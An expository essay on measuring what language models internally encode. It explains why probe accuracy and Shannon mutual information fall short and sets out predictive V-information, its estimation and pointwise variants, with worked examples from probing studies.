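# Usable information and description length as measures of what a model internally knows

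## The question, and why probe accuracy and Shannon information do not answer it

Probing is a way to find out what information a neural network's internal states hold. A language model turns a text into long lists of numbers, layer after layer, before it outputs its next word. To probe the model, a researcher trains a small separate predictor to read some property of the text from those numbers, such as a word's part of speech, the truth of a statement, or the sum of two integers. When the predictor does well, people often say that the model "encodes" or "knows" the property. Two families of measures are meant to make this claim precise. Predictive V-information measures how much a predictor of limited power can predict from the internal state. Description-length probing measures how much data, or how complicated a predictor, is needed to read the property. Both are meant to address defects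 in two simpler measures, probe accuracy and Shannon mutual information.

In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave three-digit additions such as 652+185 to Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They chose 800 additions so that the model got the first digit of the sum wrong in half of them. They then trained predictors to read the first digit of the *true* sum from the model's internal state at the end of the prompt, just before it answers. In the last layers, the better predictors were right more than 90 percent of the time on additions not used in training. A predictor that could see only the answer the model was about to give would have been right about half the time. So even if the better predictors were right on every addition the model got right, they must also have been right on roughly 80 percent of those it got wrong.

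Sun and colleagues read a *representation*, the vector of activations that a model computes at a given layer and token position. (A token is a word, a piece of a word or, in Gemma's case, a single digit.) The model uses the last representation to compute *logits*, one raw score for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities, which are used to choose the next token. A *probe* is a predictor that a researcher trains on labelled examples to read a property from a representation while the model stays fixed. Many probes are linear, meaning they score each possible label by a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) probe adds one or more layers of nonlinear units between the vector and the scores, so it can learn more complicated rules.

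Does Gemma know the answers to the sums it gets wrong? No measurement can settle this question as worded, because it doesn't specify what to measure or what result would count against Gemma knowing them. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) remarks that the literature has no well-defined notion of knowledge for language models. The natural candidates for a measure are probe accuracy, which researchers already compute, and Shannon information, which they wish they could compute.

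### Entropy, log loss and mutual information

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked the small model Qwen3-0.6B whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half the conclusions were valid, and the other half had each been made invalid by a single edit. The model answered YES every time. A linear probe on its internal states correctly classified 89.8 percent of the same items, although the probe's training data contained no argument with the same logical structure.

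The *entropy* of a label Y measures how uncertain the label is before anyone looks at anything:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

For a balanced yes/no label, both probabilities are one half and the entropy is 1 bit. *Log loss* scores a prediction by the probability q it gave to the correct label. The loss is −log₂ q, also measured in bits because it is the length of the code needed to send that label to someone who has the same predictions. The loss is 1 bit when q is 0.5, 0.15 bits when q is 0.9, and 3.32 bits when q is 0.1.

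Suppose a probe always assigns probability 0.9 to one of the two labels, and that label is correct nine times in ten. Its average log loss is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or about 0.47 bits. Without the representation, no predictor can average less than 1 bit, so using the representation reduces the loss by 0.53 bits per label. A second probe picks the same labels but assigns each a probability of 0.999. Both probes are 90 percent accurate, but the second has an average loss of 0.998 bits, almost no improvement on 1 bit.

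*Mutual information* is the largest saving that any predictor could achieve:

I(Y; R) = H(Y) − H(Y | R)

Here H(Y | R) is the average log loss of an ideal predictor that uses the true probability of each label given the representation R, however hard that probability is to compute. No real probe can have a lower average loss, so a probe's saving is a lower bound on I(Y; R). From the round-number probe, we know that I(Y; R) is at least 0.53 bits. An answer that is always YES has zero mutual information with the label.

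Mutual information also satisfies the *data processing inequality*, which means that applying any function c to R can lose information about Y but cannot add any, so I(Y; c(R)) is no larger than I(Y; R).

### Why a high probe accuracy proves little

Sun and colleagues considered the objection that their probes, rather than the model, might be doing the addition. The prompt contains both numbers, so a probe with enough capacity might find them in the representation and learn from its training labels to add them. To test this, they trained MLP probes on layer 5 of the 26-layer network to read the individual digits of the two numbers, and these probes got between 88 and 100 percent right. But probes for the sum did well only much deeper in the network. The argument is that if the probes were doing the addition, they should have managed it wherever the numbers were available.

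This is decent evidence, but it assumes that digits a probe can read at layer 5 are as easy to add there as they are twenty layers later. The probes had about 560 training examples, which may be enough for a small network to learn to add the two numbers in the form that deep layers hold them, but not in the form that early layers do. Sun and colleagues do not claim to have found a clean representation of the correct answer. They think it more plausible that the probes refine partial and noisy information about the result.

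Hewitt and Liang (2019) stated a general form of this worry, which predates arithmetic probes, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. If a representation keeps all the information in the text, a flexible enough probe can learn any task from it, given enough labelled examples. Their remedy was to measure how much a probe can learn when there is nothing linguistic to find. They studied part-of-speech tagging on ELMo, a language model of the period, using a corpus with 45 tags. For their *control task*, they gave each word type in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it for every occurrence of that word. If "walk" draws the adverb tag, it is labelled an adverb in every sentence. Grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so a probe can do well only by recognising each word and remembering its tag. *Selectivity* is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

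| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are practically tied on real tags, but the large MLP also gets nearly 93 percent on random tags, so its 97.3 is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech in particular. On a harder task, finding the word on which each word depends grammatically, an MLP probe did slightly better on the random control than on the real task (93.0 against 92.3). Dropout, the usual way of restraining a probe, did not reliably help. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. Probes on ELMo's first layer were more accurate than those on its second (97.2 against 96.6) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer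 simply makes it easier to identify each word.

Control tasks remain in use. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) builds one for part-of-speech tags, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, still presents them as the baseline for probe accuracy. The survey also treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property", which is too strong a conclusion for a few reasons.

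Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, point out that the best possible solution to a control task is a lookup table that returns the tag each word had in training and gives new words the most common tag. Choosing probes for selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising, even though speakers can only learn some parts of a language, such as its vocabulary, by memorising them. The control score also depends on the representation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports the same random-tag task on a model with random, untrained weights, where accuracy dropped substantially under all three probing methods compared. So part of what selectivity subtracts is how easily a probe can recognise words in the representation.

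A case like Gemma's sums raises a worse problem. Suppose someone assigned a random digit to each addition and tested the probe on additions it had not seen. The probe would score at chance, since nothing links the new labels to the old ones, and selectivity would look excellent even if the probe had itself learned to add. Random labels can detect a probe that memorises, but not one that has learned a rule such as addition.

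Another control keeps the task but replaces the trained model with a randomly initialised network of the same architecture. Any accuracy the same probe reaches on that network cannot come from what the model learned in training. Zhang and Bowman used this baseline in 2018 and found that training the probe on less data helped to distinguish trained representations from random ones. The check is useful, but it gives only a difference between two accuracies, and each accuracy still depends on both what the representation provides and what the probe learned from its labels.

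### Why mutual information does not help either

Pimentel and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from the same difficulty. They argue that if probing is meant to measure how much information a representation holds about a label, researchers should estimate mutual information, and the probe is only a tool for doing so. Every probe gives a lower bound on mutual information and the strongest probe gives the tightest one, so they think researchers should stop restricting their probes. On this view, there is no difference between "the representation encodes the structure" and "the probe learned the task".

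This is attractive because the answer no longer depends on the choice of probe. But Pimentel and colleagues then proved that it does not depend on the model either. Their argument uses BERT, a widely used text encoder, and goes as follows.

Let S be a sentence, T the label of interest, and BERT(S) the sequence of representations that BERT computes, one per word. BERT is deterministic, so BERT(S) is a function of S. The data processing inequality then gives I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S)), which means the representations contain no more information about the label than the sentence does.

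Next comes the assumption: no two different sentences, and no two positions in a sentence, ever receive the same vector. A map that never sends two inputs to the same place is *injective*, and one can run it backwards. So each sequence of representations belongs to exactly one sentence, and there is an inverse function, BERT⁻¹, that recovers the sentence from its representations. (Pimentel and colleagues call the map a bijection, a perfect pairing between sentences and the sequences BERT produces.)

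The inverse is a function too, so the data processing inequality applies a second time, now to the step from the representations back to the text:

I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S)) ≥ I(T; BERT⁻¹(BERT(S))) = I(T; S)

The quantities at both ends are the same, so everything between them must equal that quantity. The representations therefore hold exactly as much information about any label as the sentence does. Under the assumption, even a single word's vector holds this much information, because it too belongs to only one sentence.

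The argument depends on the assumption that different sentences get different vectors, which Pimentel and colleagues call mild. They reason that there are countably many sentences but uncountably many points in the vector space, so if sentences were placed there at random, the probability of two sharing a point would be zero. But a trained network does not place sentences at random. It applies normalisations and other operations that individually map different inputs to the same output, and training might in principle have mapped some sentences to the same point.

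Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, closed most of this gap for decoder-only transformers, the kind of model behind today's chatbots, which read text from left to right. (BERT reads in both directions, so their theorem does not cover it.) For two different prompts, they treat the distance between the last-token representations as a function of the model's weights. With the usual components, this function is real-analytic, a strong kind of smoothness, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. It is not zero everywhere, because one can choose weights that separate the prompts by making an attention head attend to the first token where they differ. Random initialisation therefore has probability zero of giving both prompts the same representation. Training does not make the representations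 coincide either, because a step of gradient descent, the standard training procedure, cannot map a region of weights with volume into a set with none. Since there are finitely many prompts up to a given length, the result holds for all of them at once.

They also searched for collisions among 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found none in any model or layer they tested. In the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two prompts were 0.62 apart, while the threshold for a collision was one millionth. They also built an algorithm, SipIt, that reconstructs the text from a layer's states. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens given to GPT-2 Small, it recovered every token, taking 28 seconds on average.

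The proof treats weights and activations as real numbers, but computers store them with finite precision. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) notes that the guarantee doesn't cover gradient clipping or low-precision training updates. On large samples of prompts, he too found no collisions at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but rounding them to 4 bits produced a modest number, mostly in deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found none at 4 bits, but they rounded the weights, which leaves the representations finely graded. The assumption can therefore fail in practice under harsh enough rounding, though it looks safe for a model running normally.

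The text "327+471=" determines the sum, and Gemma's state at the equals sign determines the text. The state therefore holds complete information about the first digit of the sum, in early layers as well as late ones, whether or not Gemma gets the addition right. The same is true of a copy of Gemma with random weights, since the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues covers models at initialisation. If the prompt contains the product of two large primes, the state holds full information about both factors. The same reasoning applies to factual questions, because the wording of a question determines its correct answer as long as the relevant facts don't change. In Shannon's sense, a model "knows" whatever its input determines, and we can work that out without examining the model.

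Comparing the Shannon information in internal states and outputs fails for the same reason. In the yes/no case of Villuri and colleagues, the internal states would carry the full 1 bit by theorem, and the constant answer would carry 0 bits. Any difference in this gap between models would come from their answers alone.

Nikolaou and colleagues take a more optimistic view of injectivity as a sound foundation for probing, because a probe's failure cannot be due to missing information. That is right, but by the same reasoning a probe's success adds no evidence that the information is present, because injectivity already guarantees it. The probes of Villuri and colleagues barely beat chance through layer 4 of Qwen3-0.6B and levelled off near their best by layer 16. By the data processing inequality, the information in the network's states, taken a whole layer at a time, cannot have grown over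 those layers, so it must have become easier to read.

The estimates of Pimentel and colleagues show the same thing in practice. For each estimate, they trained 50 MLP probes and kept the best. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. BERT's vectors should hold at least as much information about part of speech, because under the assumption the word, and hence its fastText vector, can be computed from them. But in Turkish the estimate for BERT was 0.13 bits lower. This is an estimation error, which arose because the probes had a finite training set and learned to predict part of speech better from the fastText vectors. Researchers who try to measure mutual information therefore end up measuring what a particular probe could learn from particular data.

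### What a better definition has to supply

Pimentel and colleagues conclude that research should turn to "ease of extraction" and that this notion needs a rigorous definition, which they do not attempt. The failures above show much about what that definition must contain.

Probe accuracy needs a baseline, because some of what a probe reads is available to anyone who has the text, without the model. Villuri and colleagues measure their probe by AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen valid conclusion above a randomly chosen invalid one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probe reached 0.964, but just counting the words that the conclusion shares with the premises gave 0.759. Only the probe's improvement over such a baseline can tell us about the model's own processing, and which baseline to subtract depends on the claim someone wants to make.

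A measure of usable information must account for how hard the information is to extract. SipIt recovers a prompt in seconds from the states at every position. Exact recovery from the last state alone is possible in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for future work. Mutual information with the prompt is the same in both cases. Accuracy at the end of training also doesn't show how many examples the probe needed. When Hewitt and Liang cut the probe's training set, accuracy on real part-of-speech tags held up better than accuracy on random ones, so the real tags took fewer examples to learn. Description-length probing measures this kind of difference in bits.

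It also needs a common scale for comparing the model's outputs with its internal states. Gekhman and colleagues asked Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus whose name contains the name of a BMW engine. The model assigned a probability of 0.761 to writing "BMW" and close to zero to writing the correct answer, "Volvo Buses". A probe on the internal states gave "Volvo Buses" 0.465 and "BMW" 0.024. Subtracting 0.465 from 0.761 would be meaningless, because the first is a classifier's confidence that an answer is correct and the second is the probability of producing a string. Gekhman and colleagues instead counted how often each method ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one. The model's own probabilities did so in 3 of 8 pairs, and the probe did so in all 8. These counts are comparable, although ranking discards how confident either method was.

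A definition of usable information must specify the reader's limits, because an unlimited reader can recover everything the input determines, and results depend on which limits are chosen. Sun and colleagues tried a probe that fits the digit as a single number along one direction in the representation, and it failed at every layer. Another probe, with only twice as many weights, projects the representation onto a plane and reads the digit from the angle. It recovered the true digit more than 90 percent of the time from the same states. The two probes differ in the set of functions each can compute, a difference that parameter counts would hardly capture. Predictive V-information therefore starts by specifying the set of functions a reader can use.

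## Choosing who reads the representation: predictive V-information

Shannon's measure assumes an ideal predictor that can compute any function of a representation. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) also defines information as a reduction in log loss, but limits the predictor to a chosen set of functions, V. The amount of information in a representation then depends on V as well as on the representation and the label.

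### The definitions

Write Y for the label and R for the representation. A prediction function f takes either a value r of R or an empty input, ∅, and returns a probability for every label. So f[r](y) is the probability it gives to label y after receiving r, and f[∅](y) is the probability it gives with no representation to go on. A *predictive family* is a set V of such functions that meets a condition Xu and colleagues call *optional ignorance*:

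If a function f in V can output a distribution P, then V also contains a function f′ that outputs P for every input r and for the empty input ∅.

In other words, if the reader can make a prediction for some input, it can also make that prediction while ignoring its input. Linear probes usually meet this condition. They turn weighted sums into probabilities with a *softmax*, the same formula that turns a model's logits into probabilities. If all the weights are zero, the output depends only on the intercepts, which can produce any distribution that gives every label nonzero probability. A probe without intercepts generally fails the condition, because with zero weights it can only give all labels the same probability.

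The measure itself takes three lines:

H_V(Y) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[∅](Y)]

H_V(Y | R) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[R](Y)]

I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | R)

E is the average over the distribution that the items and labels come from. The infimum, inf, is the lowest value that this average reaches or gets arbitrarily close to. The *V-entropy* H_V(Y) is therefore the best log loss the reader can achieve without the representation, the *conditional V-entropy* H_V(Y | R) is the best it can achieve with it, and the *V-information* I_V(R → Y) is the difference. If the earlier probe that saved 0.53 bits per label is the best linear one, the representation holds 0.53 bits of linear V-information about that label. (The similar term *conditional V-information* refers to what a representation adds to a baseline that the reader already has.)

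A small example shows why optional ignorance is necessary. Suppose V contained a single function, which gives each label probability one half when it has no input. When it has the representation, it gives "yes" probability 0.9 if a certain unit is active and "no" probability 0.9 if it isn't. If the labels are balanced and the unit is unrelated to them, the function gives the correct label probability 0.9 half the time and 0.1 the other half, for an average loss of 1.74 bits. Subtracting this from the 1-bit loss without the representation gives −0.74 bits, as if an irrelevant representation had removed information. With optional ignorance, V would also contain a function that always gives each label probability one half, and the result would be zero.

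### How V-information behaves

Xu and colleagues prove that V-information is never negative. Optional ignorance lets the reader keep using the distribution that works best without R, so receiving R cannot raise the lowest achievable loss. They also prove that V-information is zero when R and Y are independent. In that case, a function that varies its prediction with R only switches between distributions that the reader could have used without R, so its average loss can't be lower than the loss of the best one.

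Both entropies are monotone in V: if V is a subset of a larger family U, then H_U(Y) is no higher than H_V(Y), and H_U(Y | R) is no higher than H_V(Y | R). A more powerful reader can still find less information, because V-information is the first entropy minus the second, and enlarging the family can lower the first by more. Take a balanced binary label that equals the representation exactly, and a family whose functions can only give probability 0.99 to one label and 0.01 to the other. Without the representation, the average loss is 3.33 bits, because half of those confident guesses are wrong. With it, the loss is about 0.015 bits. The V-information is then about 3.31 bits, although the label has only 1 bit of entropy. If we add a function to the family that always gives one half to each label, the V-entropy drops to 1 bit, the conditional V-entropy does not change, and the V-information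 falls to about 0.99 bits.

The same example qualifies the statement in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2022) that mutual information is an upper bound on V-information. The bound holds if V can match the label frequencies, because H_V(Y) then equals the ordinary entropy H(Y), while H_V(Y | R) can't be lower than H(Y | R). Softmax probes with intercepts can match any label frequencies, so enlarging a family of them never lowers V-information, and no such family yields more than I(Y; R).

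Unlike mutual information, V-information can also differ depending on which variable is used to predict the other. Cryptographers rely on functions, such as multiplying two large primes, that are easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to invert. A reader that can run any polynomial-time algorithm therefore gets complete information about the product from the primes, but almost no usable information about the primes from the product.

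Mutual information and the variance explained by linear regression are both special cases of V-information. V-information equals mutual information when V is Ω, the set of all prediction functions, because Ω contains Shannon's ideal predictor. For the regression case, suppose the labels are numbers and every function in V predicts the label with a bell curve of variance one half, centred on a linear function of the representation, or on a constant if there is no representation. The log loss in *nats* (the unit that natural logarithms give; 1 bit is 0.693 nats) is then the squared error plus a constant. The constant cancels in the subtraction, so the V-information is the variance that the best linear regression explains, or R² times the variance of the label. This quantity depends on the label's units, so recording lengths in centimetres instead of metres multiplies it by 10,000. It is therefore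 not on the same scale as the V-information in bits that a classification probe yields.

### Why computation can create usable information

Xu and colleagues use an encrypted message as their main example. With unlimited computation, anyone could recover the plain text from a message encrypted with RSA, so the encrypted and plain texts have the same mutual information with anything the message is about. But if V is a class of ordinary language-processing functions, the encrypted text has almost no V-information about the message's topic, and the decrypted text has much more. Decryption is a function applied to the data, so processing the data has increased its V-information.

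We can calculate exact values in a smaller example. Let a and b be independent fair bits, and let the label Y be their XOR, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are equal. The representation is the pair (a, b).

A linear probe gives each input a score s(a, b) = w₁a + w₂b + c, where a positive score means that Y is probably 1. To predict well, the probe must give positive scores to (0,1) and (1,0) and negative scores to (0,0) and (1,1). But both pairs of scores add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c, so raising the total for the inputs labelled 1 raises the total for the inputs labelled 0 by the same amount. A confident wrong prediction raises the loss by more than an equally confident correct one lowers it, so the average loss is lowest when every score is zero. Each label then has probability one half, and the average loss is 1 bit.

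A two-layer probe can compute max(0, a + b) and max(0, a + b − 1) in its first layer. The first minus twice the second equals the XOR of a and b, and large enough output weights bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero. A linear probe can do equally well if a layer of the model has already computed the XOR and stored it in its own unit.

| Representation | Reader | V-information | Mutual information |
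|---|---|---|---|
| The two bits | Linear | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| The two bits | Two-layer | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| The XOR, computed by a layer | Linear | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The linear probe on the two bits would have looked better if judged by accuracy. A linear rule that answers 1 unless both bits are 0 is right on three of the four inputs. But its one mistake adds at least as much log loss as its three correct answers remove, however the probe sets its confidence. So a family can reach 75 percent accuracy on a balanced label and still have no V-information.

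Xu and colleagues describe such cases as violations of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist*, by Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024), objects that nothing is violated, because processing only makes existing information more usable. The disagreement is about wording, since the inequality is a theorem about mutual information and V-information is a different quantity.

A version of the inequality still holds for some kinds of processing. Suppose that applying a function t and then any member of V is always equivalent to applying a single member of V. Any prediction a member of V can make from t's output can then also be made by a member of V from the original input, so t cannot add V-information. For linear readers, this covers every linear transformation, so rotating, stretching or linearly mixing the numbers in a vector adds nothing. If linear V-information rises from one layer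 of a language model to the next at the same token, the cause must be nonlinear processing or material that the attention heads brought in from other tokens. The improvement that Villuri and colleagues saw across the layers of Qwen3-0.6B fits this description.

V-information can distinguish between representations that, by the injectivity theorem, have the same mutual information. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gives an extreme example in which numbering the sentences would match BERT's representations in mutual information, even though BERT's are obviously more useful.

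### Estimating it from data

Nobody knows the true distribution of items and labels, so researchers must estimate V-information from a sample. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) sets out the usual procedure. Researchers train one predictor from V on the inputs with their labels, and another on the same labels with a constant in place of every input, such as an empty string for a text model or a vector of zeros for a probe. The second predictor can only learn how common each label is. They then subtract the first predictor's average log loss on held-out items from the second's. For probes, this is ordinary probing with log loss in place of accuracy.

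The estimate depends on how close training comes to the best function in V. For a linear softmax probe, the training loss has no local minima that aren't global, although the function that best fits the training sample may not be the best for the distribution. Training is less certain to come close to the best function when V is a larger family. In *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as their predictor and acknowledge that they assume it reaches the optimum.

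Overfitting also affects V-information more than accuracy. Ethayarajh and colleagues fine-tuned four language models for ten passes over SNLI, a large set of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. By the tenth pass, test accuracy had fallen only slightly from its peak, but estimated V-information was at its lowest for all four models. The models had become less certain of many correct labels long before they started choosing wrong ones. A researcher who chooses a probe's training length or regularisation by its accuracy can therefore underestimate the V-information.

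Estimates can be slightly negative, although the true value cannot. When Ethayarajh and colleagues gave BERT only the first sentence of each SNLI pair, which should be useless, the average saving was 0.032 bits for one of the labels and −0.016 for each of the other two. In *Data Checklist*, Zhang and colleagues deal with this noise by counting an estimate as positive only if it exceeds 0.01 bits, a threshold they set by hand and advise others to adjust.

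Xu and colleagues offer something firmer, a limit on the estimation error. It is a PAC ("probably approximately correct") bound, which means that it holds with a stated probability whatever the distribution of the data. It applies to an estimate that fits and scores the predictors on the same N examples:

|I_V − Î_V| ≤ 4ℜ_N + 2B √(2 ln(1/δ) / N), with probability at least 1 − 2δ

Here Î_V is the estimate. ℜ_N is the *Rademacher complexity* of the family's log-probabilities, which measures how well they can fit pure noise on N examples. It accounts for overfitting, is larger for richer families and typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. B limits how extreme predictions can be, since the natural logarithm of any probability that a function in V assigns must lie between −B and B.

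Setting B = 5 nats means that no label gets a probability below about 0.7 percent, and setting δ = 0.05 means that the bound holds with probability 90 percent. With 1,000 examples, the second term is then 2 × 5 × √(2 × 3.00 / 1,000), or about 0.77 nats. This is more than the entropy of a balanced binary label, which is 0.69 nats, so even without the Rademacher term the bound doesn't exclude any value that the V-information could have. The second term falls to 0.1 nats with about 60,000 examples and to about 0.08 nats with 100,000.

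Lowering B tightens the bound but weakens the reader. With B = 1, the term at 1,000 examples drops to 0.15 nats. No probability may then fall below 0.37, so the reader can assign at most 0.63 to either value of a binary label, which limits V-information to 0.23 nats. An ordinary softmax probe with unlimited weights has no finite B, so the theorem doesn't apply to it unless its weights or confidence are capped.

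Datasets for studying what models know are often far too small for this guarantee. Villuri and colleagues had 1,200 conclusions, which makes the same term 0.71 nats, and Sun and colleagues had only 800 additions. Their findings can still be informative, because a bound that must cover every possible distribution is usually much wider than the real error. Held-out items also support a more modest claim. Suppose a fixed, already trained probe saves an average of 0.5 bits per item on 400 independent held-out items, with a standard deviation of 1 bit across items. The standard error is then 0.05 bits. If the label is balanced by design, the V-entropy is exactly 1 bit, and the result is good evidence that the family can save at least 0.4 bits per item.

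The family might be able to save more than 0.6, because some other function in V might do much better and the training set may have been too small to find it. So a small set of facts can show that information is usable by a given reader, but rarely that it is absent. As a partial check, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest training on growing fractions of the data to see whether the estimate levels off. On SNLI, 80 percent of the training set gave the same estimate as all of it. If the estimate hasn't levelled off, they recommend a measure from *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) that defines information relative to an agent with limited data instead of treating the shortage as an error.

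### Can a single fact have a score?

V-information is an average over a distribution of items. People who ask whether a model knows something usually have one fact in mind, so it would be convenient to have a value for each item. Ethayarajh and colleagues define one, *pointwise V-information* (PVI). Let g be the best function in V without the representation and g′ the best with it. For an item with representation r and correct label y,

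PVI(r → y) = −log₂ g[∅](y) + log₂ g′[r](y)

This is the number of bits that the representation saves on that one label. Averaged over the whole distribution, it gives the V-information.

PVI can be negative for a particular item, though its average can't, because the function that predicts best over the whole distribution can still predict poorly on some items. For a balanced binary label, an item whose correct label gets probability 0.9 has a PVI of 0.85 bits, and one whose correct label gets 0.1 has a PVI of −2.32 bits. A correct prediction can also have a negative PVI. If 80 percent of all labels are "yes" and the reader gives "yes" a probability of only 0.6 on an item labeled "yes", it predicts the right label, but the PVI is −0.42 bits.

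There is fairly good evidence that PVI measures something stable about items when the dataset holds a lot of usable information for the models. On SNLI, PVI values correlated above 0.85 between BERT training runs with different random seeds, and above 0.80 between different models. Items on which human annotators agreed more had higher PVI on average. On CoLA, a dataset of grammaticality judgements that holds less usable information for these models, the correlations between models were only 0.40 to 0.65.

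Reading a high value as knowledge is a further step. *Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly* (2023), which adapts PVI to models that learn from examples in their prompt, takes a high PVI as a sign that the model represents the input well. But the value also depends on the other items in the dataset. Ethayarajh and colleagues give the example of the review "That was great!", which should have a different PVI among restaurant reviews than among film reviews, because g and g′ would be different for the two datasets. Similarly, a fact about a bus manufacturer could score differently in a dataset about companies than in one about vehicles, even with the same language model.

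Another difficulty is that a correct answer can have negative PVI even when the probe ranks it above the wrong ones. On the Volvo B58 question from the study by Gekhman and colleagues, the probe gave the correct answer, "Volvo Buses", 0.465, which was higher than every wrong answer it was compared with. "BMW" got 0.024. If half of the answers in the training data were correct, the PVI of "Volvo Buses" is about −0.10 bits. Most of the evidence that the probe can tell the answers apart comes from the wrong ones. For "BMW", with the label "incorrect", the PVI is 0.97 bits.

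Low values are just as ambiguous. One of the lowest in SNLI, −7.9 bits, is for a pair in which the first sentence describes a laughing woman and the second says she is not laughing. The dataset wrongly labels this pair as an entailment, and the value is low because BERT correctly gave that label a low probability.

V-information is also zero for any single fact, whatever the representation contains, because the fact's label doesn't vary and so its V-entropy is zero. It measures how well items can be told apart, so "the model holds 0.8 bits about whether this statement is true" only makes sense if the statement is treated as a member of some population. A positive PVI on one yes/no item is also weak evidence, because a probe that guesses confidently will get half of such items right.

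Averaging PVI over groups of items is more useful. For example, the mean PVI over the sums Gemma got wrong would show how much the representation helps the probe on those sums. Ethayarajh and colleagues caution that such a mean is not the V-information of the subset, because the predictors were trained on the full distribution.

*LUMOS* (2026) uses a similar average to measure a model's internal knowledge. It pairs each question once with a correct answer and once with an incorrect one, and trains a linear probe on the last token's state to tell them apart. The reported score is the average probability of being correct that the probe assigns to the correct answers in the test set. Leaving out the incorrect answers is a weakness. A probe that gave 0.8 to every test answer, right or wrong, would score 0.8, but its average saving in log loss over both kinds of answer would be −0.32 bits, which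 is worse than a coin flip.

### What each choice of reader makes the claim mean

Two values of V-information are comparable if they differ in only one ingredient. Frey and Ethayarajh list the options, which include using different inputs with the same family and different families with the same input. Comparing two layers of one model with linear probes is straightforward, but comparing two models whose states have different widths is less straightforward because all linear functions of 2,000 numbers and all linear functions of 4,000 numbers are different families V.

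Linear readers are the most common choice. Hewitt and colleagues describe the choice of V as a hypothesis about how a representation encodes a property, and they decline to name any family as the correct one. With a linear V, positive V-information means that weighted sums of the activations predict the label better than the label frequencies alone do. A result near zero is evidence only against a linear encoding. Almudévar and Ortega (2026) note in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* that a representation can have high mutual information with a label but very little linear V-information if the encoding is highly nonlinear. Researchers have also tried other forms of encoding. Hewitt and Manning proposed in 2019 that distances between words in a syntax tree appear as squared distances between their vectors after a linear transformation, and later work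 replaced this with other geometries.

A small nonlinear network can extract everything a linear reader can and possibly more, but its success supports weaker conclusions about the model. In the XOR example, the two-layer reader extracts a full bit from the two raw bits, although nothing upstream has computed their XOR. This shows that the representation contains both bits and that a short computation can combine them. Comparing the two families is more informative than either result alone. If the two-layer reader extracts 1 bit and the linear reader extracts none, the representation contains the inputs to the computation but not its result in linear form.

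The choice of reader also matters for claims that a model "doesn't represent" something, so any such claim should specify the reader. Xu and colleagues tested methods that train a representation to hide a sensitive attribute, such as gender, from a neural network trained to predict it. On three datasets, the representations generally hid the attribute from the kind of network used in training, but other kinds of network extracted more information about it.

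The reader can also take the form of a component in the model itself. In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues argue that a probe should look exactly like a component to measure how much information that component could extract. They studied attention heads, the parts of a transformer that combine information from different words. An attention head computes a weight for every pair of words, and the probe turns these weights into a probability for every possible syntax tree of the sentence. Training adjusts the probe to favour the tree that linguists annotated. They estimated that English sentences hold 31.2 bits of information about their trees on average. The probe could extract 28.0 of these from BERT's seventh layer and 25.5 from the ninth layer of RoBERTa, a related model. It could not recover most of the information from an untrained copy of BERT's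 architecture.

None of BERT's actual heads computed weights that closely resembled syntax trees, though several heads might do so together. So this kind of V supports claims about what a component could use, but not about whether the model does use it. Probing in general has the same limit. *What do your logits know?* (2026) stresses that a probe measures whether information is available in a representation, not whether it has a causal role. At the last layer, the linear probe is a special case of the principle, because a language model's own output step is also a linear map followed by a softmax, although the probe's weights come from the researcher's labels.

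A researcher can stay closer still to the model by keeping its later layers frozen. In *stitching*, which Almudévar and Ortega analyse, the researcher trains only a simple map that converts one representation into the form that a fixed set of later layers accepts. Stitching satisfies optional ignorance if the map can output a constant vector. The frozen layers alone do not, because they are a single function that cannot ignore its input. Positive V-information here means that the model's existing layers could predict the label from the representation once the map has converted it. The simpler the map, the more of this ability can be attributed to the model.

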